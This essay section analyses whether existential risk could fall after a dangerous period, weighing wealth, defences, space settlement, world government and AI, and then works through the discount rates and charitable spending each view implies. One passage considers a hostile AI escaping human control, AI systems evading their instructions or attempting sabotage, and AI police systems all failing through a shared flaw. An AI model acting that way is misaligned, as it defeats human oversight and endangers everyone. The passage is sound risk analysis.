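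## Could the risk fall and stay low?

The critical-period and constant-risk views disagree about whether anything will bring today's high risk down for good. The risk would have to fall two-hundredfold, from 0.2% a year to the low-risk ceiling of 0.001%, and then stay at or below that level. Growing wisdom seemed too vague a reason to expect this, but other writers have proposed more specific causes: wealth, defensive technology, settlements in space, world government and AI.

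### Wealth

Some economists think countries pollute more as they industrialise and less once they are rich, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020 Aschenbrenner argued that extinction risk would follow the same path. His model, which *High risk, low reward* sets out, divides the economy into two sectors. One produces consumption, *C*, and the other produces safety, *H*. Each sector's output depends on its workers and its technology. The annual risk is

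δ × *C*^ε × *H*^(−β)

where δ, ε and β are fixed numbers, so the risk rises with consumption and falls with safety. If ε and β are both 1, only the ratio of consumption to safety matters. Doubling both leaves the risk unchanged, while an economy that produces 99 units of consumption for every unit of safety faces 99 times the risk of one that produces equal amounts.

Richer people have more reason to buy safety, because extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose by dying. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) illustrates how strong these effects could be. If someone's consumption quadruples from today's level, the next dollar is worth only an eighth as much to them, and the value of a year of life rises from about four years' consumption to about ten. Aschenbrenner proved that, under a range of conditions, a society that divided its resources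 in the best way would move them into safety fast enough to drive the risk towards zero, though the risk might rise for several centuries first.

Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the critical-period view, but he has several objections. Consumption drives climate change, but people who think extinction risk is high worry mainly about AI and engineered diseases, which become more dangerous as technology advances. He doubts that we can replace consumption with technology in the formula. In the model, the economy uses technology to produce goods, and a result proved for the goods may not hold for the technology.

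He also points out that safety technology can be dangerous. Extra workers with today's tools could stockpile food in case of an asteroid strike, but full protection would require a way to deflect asteroids. The same equipment could send one towards the Earth. Finally, Aschenbrenner's result assumes that society divides its resources in the best way. In reality, each country would rather let others pay to prevent extinction, and politicians rarely plan beyond the next election.

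### The revised growth model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. It has a single level of technology, *A*, which sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share *x* of that amount and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for disease surveillance. The annual risk is now

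δ × *A*^α × *x*^β

with α above zero, so better technology directly increases the danger. While people are poor, they consume everything they can and the risk climbs. Once they are rich enough, they give up a growing share of their possible consumption and the risk falls.

The risk falls far enough only if β is greater than α, which means that better technology lets people reduce the risk without consuming less than before. Extra consumption must also lose its value quickly as people get richer. Economists measure the speed of this decline with a number usually written γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of the next dollar, and a higher γ means a steeper drop.

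If γ is 0.5 and the paper's other figures are unchanged, the risk settles permanently at 0.5% a year, as in the constant-risk view. If γ is 1, the risk falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow for humanity to have any chance of lasting for ever. If γ is above 1, the risk falls exponentially and humanity has a real chance of lasting for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from the economics literature.

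In their simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at about 0.18% around 2049 and then declines. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on, leaving natural disasters aside. In the long run, though, the risk falls by only 0.4% of its level each year, so it would still be about 0.02% five centuries after the peak and would take roughly 1,200 years to reach 0.001%. Most people who believe in a critical period expect it to end sooner than that.

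The simulation also assumes that technology keeps improving by 2% a year. Over those 1,200 years, the amount people could consume would grow about fifty-billion-fold. MacAskill has argued that such growth must be brief, and Ord has suggested that technology may reach a ceiling. In this model, a ceiling would eventually lead to extinction, because people would stop getting richer and the risk would stop falling. If growth ended 500 years after the peak, the risk would stay near 0.02% a year and humanity would last another 5,000 years on average. Slower growth might not be enough even if it never stopped. With the paper's figures, humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time.

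Thorstad's first objection no longer applies to the new model, because technology now drives the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the possibility that the danger comes from *developing* new technologies rather than from having them. Under steady growth, the risk still rises and then falls, provided that safety measures are effective enough.

His point about dangerous safety technology is harder to dismiss. The model accounts for it only through the assumption that β is greater than α, so that progress always makes greater safety affordable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that without this assumption humanity could survive only if consumption fell towards zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilisation. But the fact that survival requires this assumption isn't evidence that it is true.

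The objection about bad policy still stands, and they largely concede it, writing that policy failures could weaken or even reverse their results about growth and risk. They do show that governments needn't care much about the distant future, since the simulation discounts future benefits by 2% a year, but somebody still has to weigh the benefits to the whole world.

We can use their formulas to see how much this matters. Suppose the world had 25 countries of equal size, and each controlled a 25th of the risk and counted only its own citizens' safety. Each would act as if human survival were worth a 25th of its true value. They would start restricting dangerous technology more than a century later than if they valued survival fully, and at any given level of technology after that, the risk would be at least 13 times as high. Humanity's chance of survival would drop from 65% to less than 3%.

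The best test of the wealth argument is whether people sacrifice a growing share of their possible income for safety as they get richer. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the sacrifice, which includes the consumption that regulations prevent. But in their simulation, people give up about 70% of their possible consumption by 2150. If the share were still tiny by then and the danger had kept growing, the model would look wrong.

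### Defensive technology

Shulman's 2022 list of reasons to expect lasting safety begins with defences against particular dangers. He thinks wealth and technology will let people withstand any natural disaster. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilising equipment could stop any disease from spreading, and countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could have the means to survive the nuclear winter that followed. If people could make most goods locally, the destruction of one region would no longer cut off supplies to the rest. He also lists settlements in space, trustworthy AI and treaties that AI systems would enforce.

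Some items on this list protect against only one kind of danger. A perfect defence against disease does nothing about nuclear war, so humanity would need all of these specific defences, and any danger without one would remain. AI or enforceable treaties might each suppress many dangers at once.

By Ord's estimates, defences that completely eliminated the risk from pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage would lower the total risk from about 18% a century to about 15%, because AI accounts for most of it. If people also eliminated the risk from AI, the remaining dangers on his list, which include unforeseen technologies and permanent dictatorship, would still come to about 5% a century, or 0.05% a year, which is fifty times the low-risk ceiling.

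General resilience could help with dangers nobody has foreseen. Local production, for example, would be useful after many kinds of disaster. But it would not protect people against an enemy that hunted down survivors.

Shulman's prediction about disease is the easiest to check. Evidence for it would be monitoring systems repeatedly detecting new pathogens early enough to contain them, and the cost of defence falling faster than the cost of attack. Evidence against it would be pathogens still spreading around the world before anyone could stop them, or laboratories still producing ones that evaded the latest defences.

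### Settling space

Sagan thought every civilisation would have to spread into space to survive. If ten settlements each had a one in six chance of destruction in a given century, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be about 1 in 60 million.

But the settlements' fates would not be fully independent. Suppose there were also a 1% chance each century of a catastrophe that killed everyone in every settlement. The risk of extinction would then be at least 1% a century, however many settlements there were. For the risk to fall to the low-risk ceiling of 0.1% a century, shared dangers could account for no more than about 1/170 of Ord's one-in-six estimate.

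Thorstad thinks they account for far more. He accepts that asteroid or supervolcano disasters would almost never strike two planets in quick succession, but Ord's estimate includes only a 1 in 10,000 risk from natural disasters. He argues that an AI system able to take over the Earth would hardly be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists", and that people able to kill everyone on Earth with a disease could probably carry it to other planets in the solar system.

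Settlements around other stars would be safer, since even a signal at the speed of light would take years to reach them. Thorstad accepts that this might help our very distant descendants, but he expects settling other stars to take many millennia. If extinction risk stays at 0.2% a year, humanity has less than a 2% chance of surviving even two thousand years.

Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that some settlements would cut themselves off. People might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and then refuse all communication. Ord thinks that a hostile AI that affected one planet would probably affect them all. Rendall answers that dangerous information can only do harm if somebody receives it. He concedes that a hostile AI might be very good at tricking people into listening, but he thinks some settlements would resist, perhaps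 with their own AI systems. Only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

He also doubts that distant settlements would have much reason to fight. He assumes that Bolivia and Bhutan are at peace because they barely interact, and he mentions a theory that barriers such as the Amazon have helped prevent wars in South America.

Readers of his essay were sceptical. One said that an automated weapon would be much easier to send across space than a human colony, and that a present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto. Other planets are much harder to live on than Earth, so a settlement would be fragile and might depend on supplies from Earth for a long time. Rendall replied that an attacker would need strange motives to pursue hermits across the solar system, and that defenders would probably have the advantage at such distances. His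 point about motives seems reasonable for human attackers, but much less so for an AI system whose goal was to acquire every available resource.

Another reader thought settlement might make extinction more likely, because any new civilisation could invent something that destroys all the others. If each of a thousand settlements had a 1 in 100,000 chance per century of doing so, the total risk would be about 1% a century. The settlements would also be too far apart for anyone to police.

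The political scientist Daniel Deudney is even more pessimistic. According to a review of his book *Dark Skies* in The Space Review, he puts space settlement in the same class of threats to humanity as nuclear war, and thinks people should delay settlement for at least several centuries. Christopher Lankhof, by contrast, argues in *Security Among The Stars* that settlement "done right" could make humanity significantly safer at a manageable cost. He wants people concerned about extinction to influence the effort early.

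A settlement that could feed itself, repair its machines and raise children for generations without supplies from Earth would be good evidence for Lankhof's view. Signs that settlers were building weapons, or learning to redirect asteroids without outside supervision, would support Deudney's. Even a successful settlement would mainly reduce natural risk at first, which is already close to or below the low-risk ceiling.

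### World government

A single political system for the whole world might remove some of the reasons countries create dangerous technology. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that such a system will probably emerge and will greatly reduce extinction risk. They would count either a world state or a union of countries that could settle disputes, make war much less likely and help its members cooperate.

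Jebari and Adler expect a world system to help reduce the risk. Only great powers have enough nuclear weapons to cause a severe nuclear winter, so preventing war between them would remove most of that danger. Rivalry is dangerous even in peacetime, because governments that fear falling behind take risks. The Soviet Union built a biological weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax. Jebari and Adler think a similar race could lead governments to neglect AI safety. A world system could also make countries pay their share of the cost of preventing disasters and build enough trust for joint projects such as asteroid deflection.

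Jebari and Adler object that Thorstad's twentyfold limit on the benefits of unity leaves out this change in how countries behave. Thorstad also seems to have underestimated the effect of a factor of twenty, since a similar factor removed nearly all of humanity's chance of survival in the growth model's example of 25 selfish countries.

Jebari and Adler draw on three traditions in the study of international relations to explain why a world system should emerge:

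- Realists think that states mainly seek security. Some of them concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons had made independent states too dangerous, and that states would have to submit to a common authority or at least restrain one another's weapons.
- Constructivists stress ideas such as honour and recognition. Alexander Wendt argues that people and nations will keep struggling until others recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee this. He guesses that it will take about 200 years.
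- Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war becomes practically impossible, as it has between members of the European Union.

Each of the three rival theories has prominent dissenters, which makes it less impressive that all three point in the same direction. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, argues that institutions merely reflect the interests of powerful states and that oceans prevent any one country from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler reply that satellites, drones and cyberattacks have made oceans a weaker barrier, but they leave it to the liberals to answer his argument about institutions.

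Their evidence on timing is also thin. They point out that global trade grew from about 25% of the world's economic output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, and that countries have created many new institutions over the past fifty years. If liberals are right about the effects of trade and institutions, these trends suggest a timescale of centuries rather than millennia. But trade can grow without countries giving up control of their weapons.

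Jebari and Adler don't estimate how low the risk would fall. A world system that halved Ord's one-in-six risk would leave about 0.09% a year. It would have to prevent more than 99% of the risk to reach the low-risk ceiling. Jebari and Adler assume that terrorists and small conflicts are unlikely to threaten human survival, but this may stop being true if the means of destruction keep getting cheaper. A world government might also become permanently oppressive.

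They end with a fairly modest claim, that the centuries "and perhaps millenia" after the dangerous period are likely to be survivable. At a risk of about 0.07% a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another thousand years, so their argument could succeed without showing that the risk will ever become very low. But a few less dangerous centuries would give people time to find other ways to reduce the risk.

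World government and space settlement also conflict. Deudney thinks a system of mutual restraint could be stable as long as Earth is the only political power, but independent settlements would end that condition. Rendall accepts that a federation of distant planets probably could not keep the peace. A plan that relied on both world government and space settlement would have to pursue them in the right order.

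The strongest evidence for Jebari and Adler's view would be rival great powers letting outsiders inspect and restrict their most dangerous weapons, and still doing so during a serious dispute. A return to unrestricted arms races would be evidence against it, even if trade kept growing.

### AI that prevents other catastrophes

In a footnote, Thorstad says that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but that the question is too complicated for his paper. This argument for the critical-period view is a large omission, because AI is the only proposed cause of lower risk that might work both quickly and against almost every danger.

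Superintelligent AI may be a step risk, a danger that ends once people have survived its arrival. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a benign system with a permanent advantage over all its competitors might then suppress the other dangers too.

Shulman describes how the risk could fall and stay low without a single all-powerful system. Much energy and material is unused today, so a hostile AI that escaped human control could multiply very quickly. He thinks the solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every person alive. If trustworthy systems had already multiplied to that extent, a new hostile one would be vastly outnumbered and would have no unused energy or material left for explosive growth.

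These systems could also act as police. Governments already prevent most large-scale private violence, and Shulman thinks AI could give them much more complete control, provided the military equipment and the economy behind it were trustworthy. To prevent wars between states, rival governments could jointly build and inspect the AI systems that enforced their treaties. He thinks such arrangements could last for billions of years.

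He also expects the world to move from one political arrangement to another until it reaches a stable one. This is a good reason to think unstable arrangements won't last, but extinction is stable too. If humanity had the same chance each century of reaching lasting safety as of dying out, it would have only an even chance of ever becoming safe. A dictatorship might also be stable, and AI police could help preserve it.

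The main objection is still that trustworthy AI might turn hostile or lose to a hostile rival. One of Shulman's critics asked why the defenders should win more than 99.9% of the time. Shulman's answer about numbers and resources is convincing if the threat is a lone newcomer, but much less so if the defenders share a hidden flaw. Trillions of systems trained in the same way might all fail together, leaving nobody to stop them.

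Variety and inspectors from rival countries would help. But a system that protected humanity would have to average at least 100,000 years between fatal failures to stay below the low-risk ceiling. Shulman's estimate of the remaining risk is a thousandth of that ceiling.

No test could establish such a figure in advance. If the system worked for a century, the method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to natural risk would show only that the annual chance of failure was probably below 2.3%. Lowering that limit to 0.001% would take about 230,000 years without a failure. People would have to look at lesser failures instead. If inspectors regularly found AI systems evading their instructions, or if one flaw affected many supposedly independent systems, we should doubt that the protection would last. A long record of catching attempted sabotage, with rival governments able to verify the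 results, would be encouraging.

Recent modelling has not settled how low the risk would be after advanced AI. Sepulveda-Jimenez compares several models of the chance that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within a thousand years. One includes a time of perils, another includes several competing dangers, and a third makes the risk depend on how technology and governance develop. He fits them to forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. His median estimates range from about 1% in a case he calls "post-alignment" to about 49% in one version of the third model.

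Those two figures equal about 0.001% and 0.067% a year, so the lower one is almost exactly at the low-risk ceiling. But Sepulveda-Jimenez finds that nearly all of the difference comes from the structure of the models rather than the evidence. We can learn little about the following nine centuries from forecasts that end in 2100. The low figure illustrates what a safe world after AI might look like, but it is very weak evidence that we will get one.

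### Is a return to safety surprising?

There is also a more general argument that the critical-period view isn't far-fetched, even if nobody can show that a particular cause will lower the risk. Thorstad treats a sharp fall in risk as a surprising prediction that needs strong support. But anyone who thinks the present is dangerous already accepts a surprising change, because the risk was very low for at least 200,000 years and then rose enormously within about a century. After that rise, the risk must either stay high or fall, and it isn't obvious that a fall would be more surprising.

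The dangers that individuals face often pass. Someone who catches a serious infection may be in great danger for a week and then recover. Someone who survives a shooting is usually about as safe afterwards as before. Hardly anyone repeatedly faces a one in four chance of death over a long period. On this argument, someone without strong evidence that the danger is permanent should give a return to safety at least a 10% chance.

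In a similar thought experiment, you go to sleep and wake in the forty-first century. Before looking around, you probably wouldn't expect the world to be as dangerous as it is today, but much of that confidence comes from the fact that you woke up. Suppose you start out thinking two possibilities are equally likely: the risk stays at 0.2% a year, or it stays there for two centuries and then drops to 0.001%. Humanity has about a 2% chance of lasting two thousand years in the first case and about a 66% chance in the second. If people were still around to wake you, you should be about 97% confident that the risk had fallen. People alive today can't use that evidence, because they don't know whether anyone will survive that long.

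The history of risk can also support the conclusion that risk will stay high for a long time. If large changes in risk are very rare and one has just happened, we should expect a long wait before the next. If the risk moves in very slow cycles, we may have thousands of dangerous years ahead. An infection is also a poor model for technology, because the immune system can eliminate a virus, but people rarely forget how to build a weapon.

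The general argument also doesn't establish when safety will return, and a dangerous period lasting ten thousand years would fit it as well as one lasting two hundred. It also gives no reason to expect a lower risk than our ancestors faced. A return to that natural level would bring the risk below the low-risk view's ceiling, or close to it, but Shulman's one in a million per century is far lower. To expect that much safety, we would need a reason to think that technology will make people safer than they were before they invented any.

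## The discount rate that each view implies

How much the distant future should count today also depends on whether the risk will fall. Someone with no pure time preference should weight a future benefit by the probability that humanity survives to receive it, as in the earlier example of a project that would save 100 lives. This means discounting the benefit at the annual extinction risk.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) derive the discount rate from a simple model in which humanity faces the same extinction risk, *M*, in every period. The model adds up the expected value of people's consumption until extinction, so it multiplies the value in period *t* by (1 − *M*)^*t*, the chance that humanity survives that long. If births exactly replace deaths, nothing else lowers the weight on future consumption, and the discount rate equals *M*. A purely selfish person would use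 a higher rate, since their own death would also stop them enjoying the future. With a 1% chance of dying and a 0.2% extinction risk each year, they would discount at about 1.2%.

Growiec and Prettner subtract population growth from the discount rate, because a growing population has more people to benefit later. The weights below are for a benefit of fixed size, such as 100 lives saved, so population growth doesn't affect them.

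Extinction risk explains very little of people's actual impatience. Growiec and Prettner report that models of whole economies typically use discount rates of around 5% a year, and that experiments on individuals give an average of about 33%. If even the 5% rate were due entirely to extinction risk, humanity would last only another 20 years on average.

### Ord's reasons for discounting

Economists usually break the discount rate into two parts, following Ramsey. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate, sets out the formula:

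discount rate = δ + η*g*

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, an extra pound counts for 2% less each year because the person receiving it is richer. The other term, δ, is the discount rate on wellbeing itself. It can include pure time preference and the chance of extinction.

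In an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord argues that the growth term is irrelevant to protecting humanity. An extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, but survival is worth at least as much to richer people, who may even have more to lose. If pure time preference is also zero, the discount rate depends only on the chance of catastrophe. Since we don't know how far people will reduce that chance, he thinks we should discount the very distant future as though we lived in the safest of the worlds we find plausible.

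His argument about growth does not cover every future benefit. The growth term still applies to a sea wall that saves our descendants money, because the savings are worth less to them if they are rich, but it doesn't apply to a project that saves their lives.

### Weights for the next 100,000 years

The table gives the present value of one unit of wellbeing at four future dates. The annual risk is 0.001% on the low-risk view and 0.2% on the constant-risk view. On the critical-period view it is 0.2% for 200 years and 0.001% after that.

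| View | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Critical-period | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Constant-risk | 0.82 | 0.14 | 2 × 10^−9 | 10^−87 |

The critical-period and constant-risk views give benefits identical weights for the first two centuries, then diverge quickly. The critical period reduces the value of all later benefits by about a third, and after it ends there is almost no further discounting. A benefit in 10,000 years is therefore worth 91% as much as one at the end of the critical period, compared with about three billionths as much on the constant-risk view.

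The loss of a third happens only once, so it doesn't affect a choice between two benefits that come after the critical period. Suppose a donor could help people either 1,000 or 2,000 years from now. The later benefit counts for 99% as much as the earlier one on both the low-risk and critical-period views, but only 14% as much on the constant-risk view.

Dickens concludes that extinction risk hardly affects the long-run discount rate on either of the first two views. This is right for benefits over the next few thousand years, but even a risk of 0.001% a year reduces the value of a benefit 100,000 years away by nearly two-thirds. If the risk after a critical period were as low as Shulman's one in a million per century, the weight on later benefits would stay at 0.67 for the whole 100,000 years.

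Ordinary rates of pure time preference have a much larger effect than extinction risk. *The discount rate is not zero* calculates that at 1% a year, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now would count for less than a third of that of one person alive today. If we discount only for extinction, the million people count as 985,000 people today on the low-risk view, about 660,000 on the critical-period view and about 50,000 on the constant-risk view. So even someone who is sure that the risk will stay high for good should care far more about those people than the 1% rate allows.

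### A choice that discounting does not affect

Some decisions are the same on all three views. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), Ord calculates the value of the future by multiplying four quantities for each moment and adding up the results: the chance of surviving until then, a factor for pure time preference, the population and its average wellbeing. He then considers developing a risky technology. With probability *s*, humanity survives and everyone's wellbeing is *k* times as high from then on. Otherwise, humanity dies out at once.

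If the future is worth *V* without the technology, it is worth *s* × *k* × *V* with it, where *s* is the chance that humanity survives the technology and *k* is the factor by which it multiplies wellbeing. The technology breaks even when *s* = 1/*k*, whatever *V* is. A technology that doubled everyone's wellbeing for good would therefore break even at a 50% chance of extinction, whether the future lasted 500 years or 100,000. The discount rate doesn't change this, because discounting shrinks the benefit and the loss by the same proportion.

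Ord finds it disconcerting that, by this reasoning, a technology that made life ten times better would be worth a 90% chance of extinction. He points out that there may be safer ways to reach the same technology, such as developing it more slowly, and that nobody should accept a high risk for something they can get at a lower one. But how long to wait does depend on discounting, since waiting postpones the benefits. The result also requires that the technology leave later extinction risk unchanged, because a technology that ended or started a critical period would change the weights.

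### Averaging when the right view is unknown

Few people can be certain which view is true. Someone who gives each of the three a one in three chance should average the weights they give a future year, rather than their discount rates, because the average weight is that person's overall probability that humanity will still exist then.

For a benefit in 10,000 years, the average weight is

(0.90 + 0.61 + 0.000000002) / 3 ≈ 0.50

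which is the same as discounting at 0.007% a year. Averaging the rates gives a very different answer. Over 10,000 years, the annual risk averages 0.001% on the low-risk view, 0.005% on the critical-period view and 0.2% on the constant-risk view. The mean of these is about 0.07%, which gives a weight of only about 0.001. Someone who used it would be acting as if humanity had one chance in 1,000 of lasting 10,000 years, while believing that it had an even chance.

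| Years from now | Average weight | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.052% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.007% |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.0016% |

The equivalent rate falls because the constant-risk view gradually stops contributing to the average weight. If that view is true, almost certainly nobody will be alive in 10,000 years, so it adds almost nothing to the weight that far ahead. The probability given to it still reduces the contribution of the other two views, but by a fixed proportion. In this example, the average weight settles at about 56% of the low-risk weight. Shulman made this point in his comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, writing that doubt about low rates imposes a constant-factor penalty instead of one that keeps growing.

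Even someone fairly confident in the constant-risk view should discount the distant future much less than that view alone implies. Someone who is 90% sure of it, and splits the remaining 10% equally between the other two views, should give a benefit in 10,000 years a weight of about 0.08. If they were completely sure, the weight would be two billionths.

One reader of the essay asked why people shouldn't just use today's risk as the discount rate and change the rate if the risk changes. Another replied that this would vastly undervalue the future if the risk were going to fall. Changing the rate later can't fix this, because a decision made today about the year 3000 depends on the weight we give that year now.

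Greaves explains that falling discount rates can lead people to make plans that they will later want to reverse, because the comparison between two future dates may change as those dates approach. In this case, people can avoid the problem by learning from their own survival. Anyone alive in a thousand years should have cut their probability for the constant-risk view from 33% to about 8%, because humanity would probably have died out by then if that view were true. They would then discount at about 0.016% a year, the rate that a careful planner today already expects them to use.

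### Weitzman's lowest rate and Gollier's reply

Weitzman, whom Shulman cited, reached a general version of this result in 1998. He argued that if the discount rate is constant but unknown, people should average the weights that the possible rates imply. The effective rate then declines over time towards the lowest possible rate. In 2001 he applied this method to 2,160 economists' opinions about the correct rate.

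Greaves notes that Weitzman gave no fundamental justification for averaging the weights. In 2004 another economist, Christian Gollier, showed that an equally natural method gives the opposite result. Suppose the interest rate over the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, and a project costs £1 today and pays out in a hundred years. Weitzman's method averages what the future payment is worth today at each rate. The project is then worthwhile if it pays at least £5.34, which implies a discount rate of about 1.7%. Gollier's alternative averages what £1 would grow to at each rate. The project then has to pay at least £75.57, which implies a rate of about 4.3%, and over longer periods the rate rises towards 5%.

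Economists call this the Gollier-Weitzman puzzle. Greaves says that neither method is correct in general, because the right test is whether a project raises expected wellbeing, and that depends on how rich people will be when they pay for it and when they benefit. She still reports a widespread consensus that something like Weitzman's conclusion holds, though economists continue to disagree about why and under what conditions.

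The puzzle is much easier to resolve for extinction risk. If each of the three views has a one in three chance of being true, there is a 50% chance that people will exist in 10,000 years, so saving 100 lives then has an expected benefit of 50 lives. Copying Gollier's method would mean averaging the reciprocals of the three weights, so a future benefit would have to be about 160 million times as large as a present one to be worth the same. That can't be right when there is a 50% chance that someone will be alive to receive the benefit. Gollier's method makes some sense for money because an investor could end up with the larger sum, but nobody can collect anything if humanity is extinct.

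Another objection is that nobody knows enough to assign a probability to each view. Greaves describes a family of theories for cases of "deep uncertainty", where the evidence doesn't single out any set of probabilities as the reasonable one. One such theory judges each policy by whichever plausible probabilities make it look worst. Under this theory, if certainty in the constant-risk view counts as plausible, a benefit in 10,000 years would be worth almost nothing. But this is an extreme form of caution, and it would lead people to neglect a future that may well exist. A defender of averaging only needs to maintain that the low-risk and critical-period views have some appreciable probability. Halving the probability of both views would only halve the weight on distant benefits.

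### A falling rate without falling danger

The discount rate can decline even if we are certain that the risk will stay constant, provided that we don't know how high it is. Suppose the unknown annual risk, *h*, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2%. In such a distribution, values near zero are the most likely and higher values become steadily less so. Averaging the survival probability over all possible values of *h* gives

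∫ 500e^(−500*h*) × e^(−*ht*) d*h* = 500 / (500 + *t*)

where the integral runs from zero upwards. The discount rate is therefore 1/(500 + *t*), exactly as in the earlier example of a slowly falling risk, but here no danger has become smaller. People who survive longer simply have better evidence that the risk was low all along.

| Years from now | Risk known to be 0.2% | Unknown constant risk averaging 0.2% |
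|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^−9 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 10^−87 | 0.005 |

This pattern resembles the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things to last longer in the future the longer they have already lasted. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the idea to signals from alien technology, defines it as an expected remaining lifetime that grows in proportion to age. The exponential example doesn't quite fit this definition, because a few very safe possibilities are enough to make the expected remaining lifetime infinite from the beginning. But the median remaining lifetime does grow with age, since after *t* years humanity has an even chance of lasting another 500 + *t* years.

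Caves describes a range of forecasts between a known, constant death rate and Gott's rule. In these forecasts, the death rate falls with age, but other knowledge about typical lifetimes still matters.

The weight of 0.005 at 100,000 years depends on the assumption that very low risks are possible. The exponential distribution gives about a 0.5% chance that the annual risk is below 0.001%, and the weight at 100,000 years comes almost entirely from risks of that size. Someone with evidence that the risk could never be below 0.1% would have to give a benefit in 100,000 years a weight of 10^−43 or less. So uncertainty about the risk gives the distant future much weight only if it includes a real possibility that the risk is very low.

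### How much governments allow for extinction

Most governments and their advisers compare costs and benefits over decades, so their discount rates depend much more on economic growth than on extinction risk. The Stern Review is the best-known case in which extinction risk has a separate figure. Greaves explains that Stern accepted the ethical case for zero pure time preference and added 0.1% a year for the risk of extinction from causes other than climate change. He assumed that consumption would grow by 1.3% a year and set η at 1, which brought the total to 1.4%. Other climate economists tended to use rates between 4% and 6%, and many said that Stern's argument for rapid action depended almost entirely on his low rate.

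The economist William Nordhaus argued that Stern's figure conflicted with the returns people earn on investments. If the true rate were even 4%, he wrote, Stern's assumptions about growth would require δ to be 2.7%. Extinction risk can't explain a δ that high, because at 2.7% a year humanity would have only about a 7% chance of surviving the century, far more pessimistic than any estimate that Dickens collected. Anyone who uses a rate as high as Nordhaus's must justify it by pure time preference, faster growth or the returns available elsewhere.

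Other critics thought Stern's allowance for extinction was too high. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that Stern had exaggerated the risk at least tenfold, which would put it at 0.01% a year or less. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters estimated the annual risk at 0.013%, close to Ng's figure, and its experts estimated it at 0.079%, closer to Stern's.

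The correction would matter little for Stern's purpose. Reducing the allowance from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers his total rate from 1.4% to 1.31%, which raises the value of a benefit in a hundred years by about 9%. The change matters far more for saving lives in the distant future, where the growth term does not apply. A life saved in 1,000 years would count for 0.90 of a life today instead of 0.37.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that someone who finds Stern's and Ng's estimates equally credible should end up with a rate much closer to Ng's. This follows from averaging the weights, but only over long periods. Over a century, an equal mixture of 0.1% and 0.01% is equivalent to a constant 0.054%, almost halfway between them. The equivalent rate falls to 0.045% over 1,000 years and 0.017% over 10,000. Averaging therefore gives a reason to favour the lower figure when choosing a site for nuclear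 waste, which may stay dangerous for thousands of years, but not when a government is planning a flood barrier.

The British government already uses discount rates that are lower for distant years than for near ones, as Weitzman's argument recommends. *A formula for success* (2020), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes the schedule, which is set out in guidance that accompanies the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public projects. Using declining rates doesn't commit the Treasury to any of the three views. The decline could reflect doubt about future growth, doubt about extinction risk or an expectation that the risk will fall.

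### How fast a charitable fund should spend

Ramsey's model uses these weights to answer Dickens's original question about charitable funds. In its simplest version, doubling a year's spending adds the same benefit whether the fund was spending £1 million or £100 million. Economists call this logarithmic utility. The investment return then doesn't affect the share of the fund that should be spent each year. Higher returns make waiting more rewarding, but they also make later spending larger, so each extra pound does less good, and the two effects cancel out.

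Under these assumptions, the fund should divide its present money among all future years in proportion to their weights and invest each year's portion until that year. This year has a weight of 1, and the weights for all years add up to 100,000 on the low-risk view, so the fund should spend about 0.001% of its money this year. The total is about 67,000 on the critical-period view and 500 on the constant-risk view, which gives shares of 0.0015% and 0.2%.

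A fund with £100 million would therefore spend £1,000 in its first year if risk is very low now, £1,500 if risk is high until a critical period ends, and £200,000 if risk is high for good. The critical-period figure is low even though the fund faces a 0.2% annual risk for the next two centuries. That risk removes only a third of the value of a very long future, so nearly all the money should still go to later years.

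No sensible foundation would plan to spend only £1,000 a year out of £100 million. The model gives this result because it leaves out every risk other than extinction. Adding Dickens's 0.5% a year for institutional failure and value drift lowers the total weights to about 200, 157 and 143.

| View | Share to spend, extinction only | With 0.5% a year for institutional failure and value drift |
|---|---|---|
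| Low-risk | 0.001% | 0.50% |
| Critical-period | 0.0015% | 0.64% |
| Constant-risk | 0.2% | 0.70% |
| One-third probability for each | 0.0018% | 0.60% |

The highest share is 200 times the lowest without value drift, but only 1.4 times the lowest with it. Except on the highest estimates of extinction risk, the danger to the fund is much greater than the danger to humanity, so the choice between the three views becomes secondary for the trustees.

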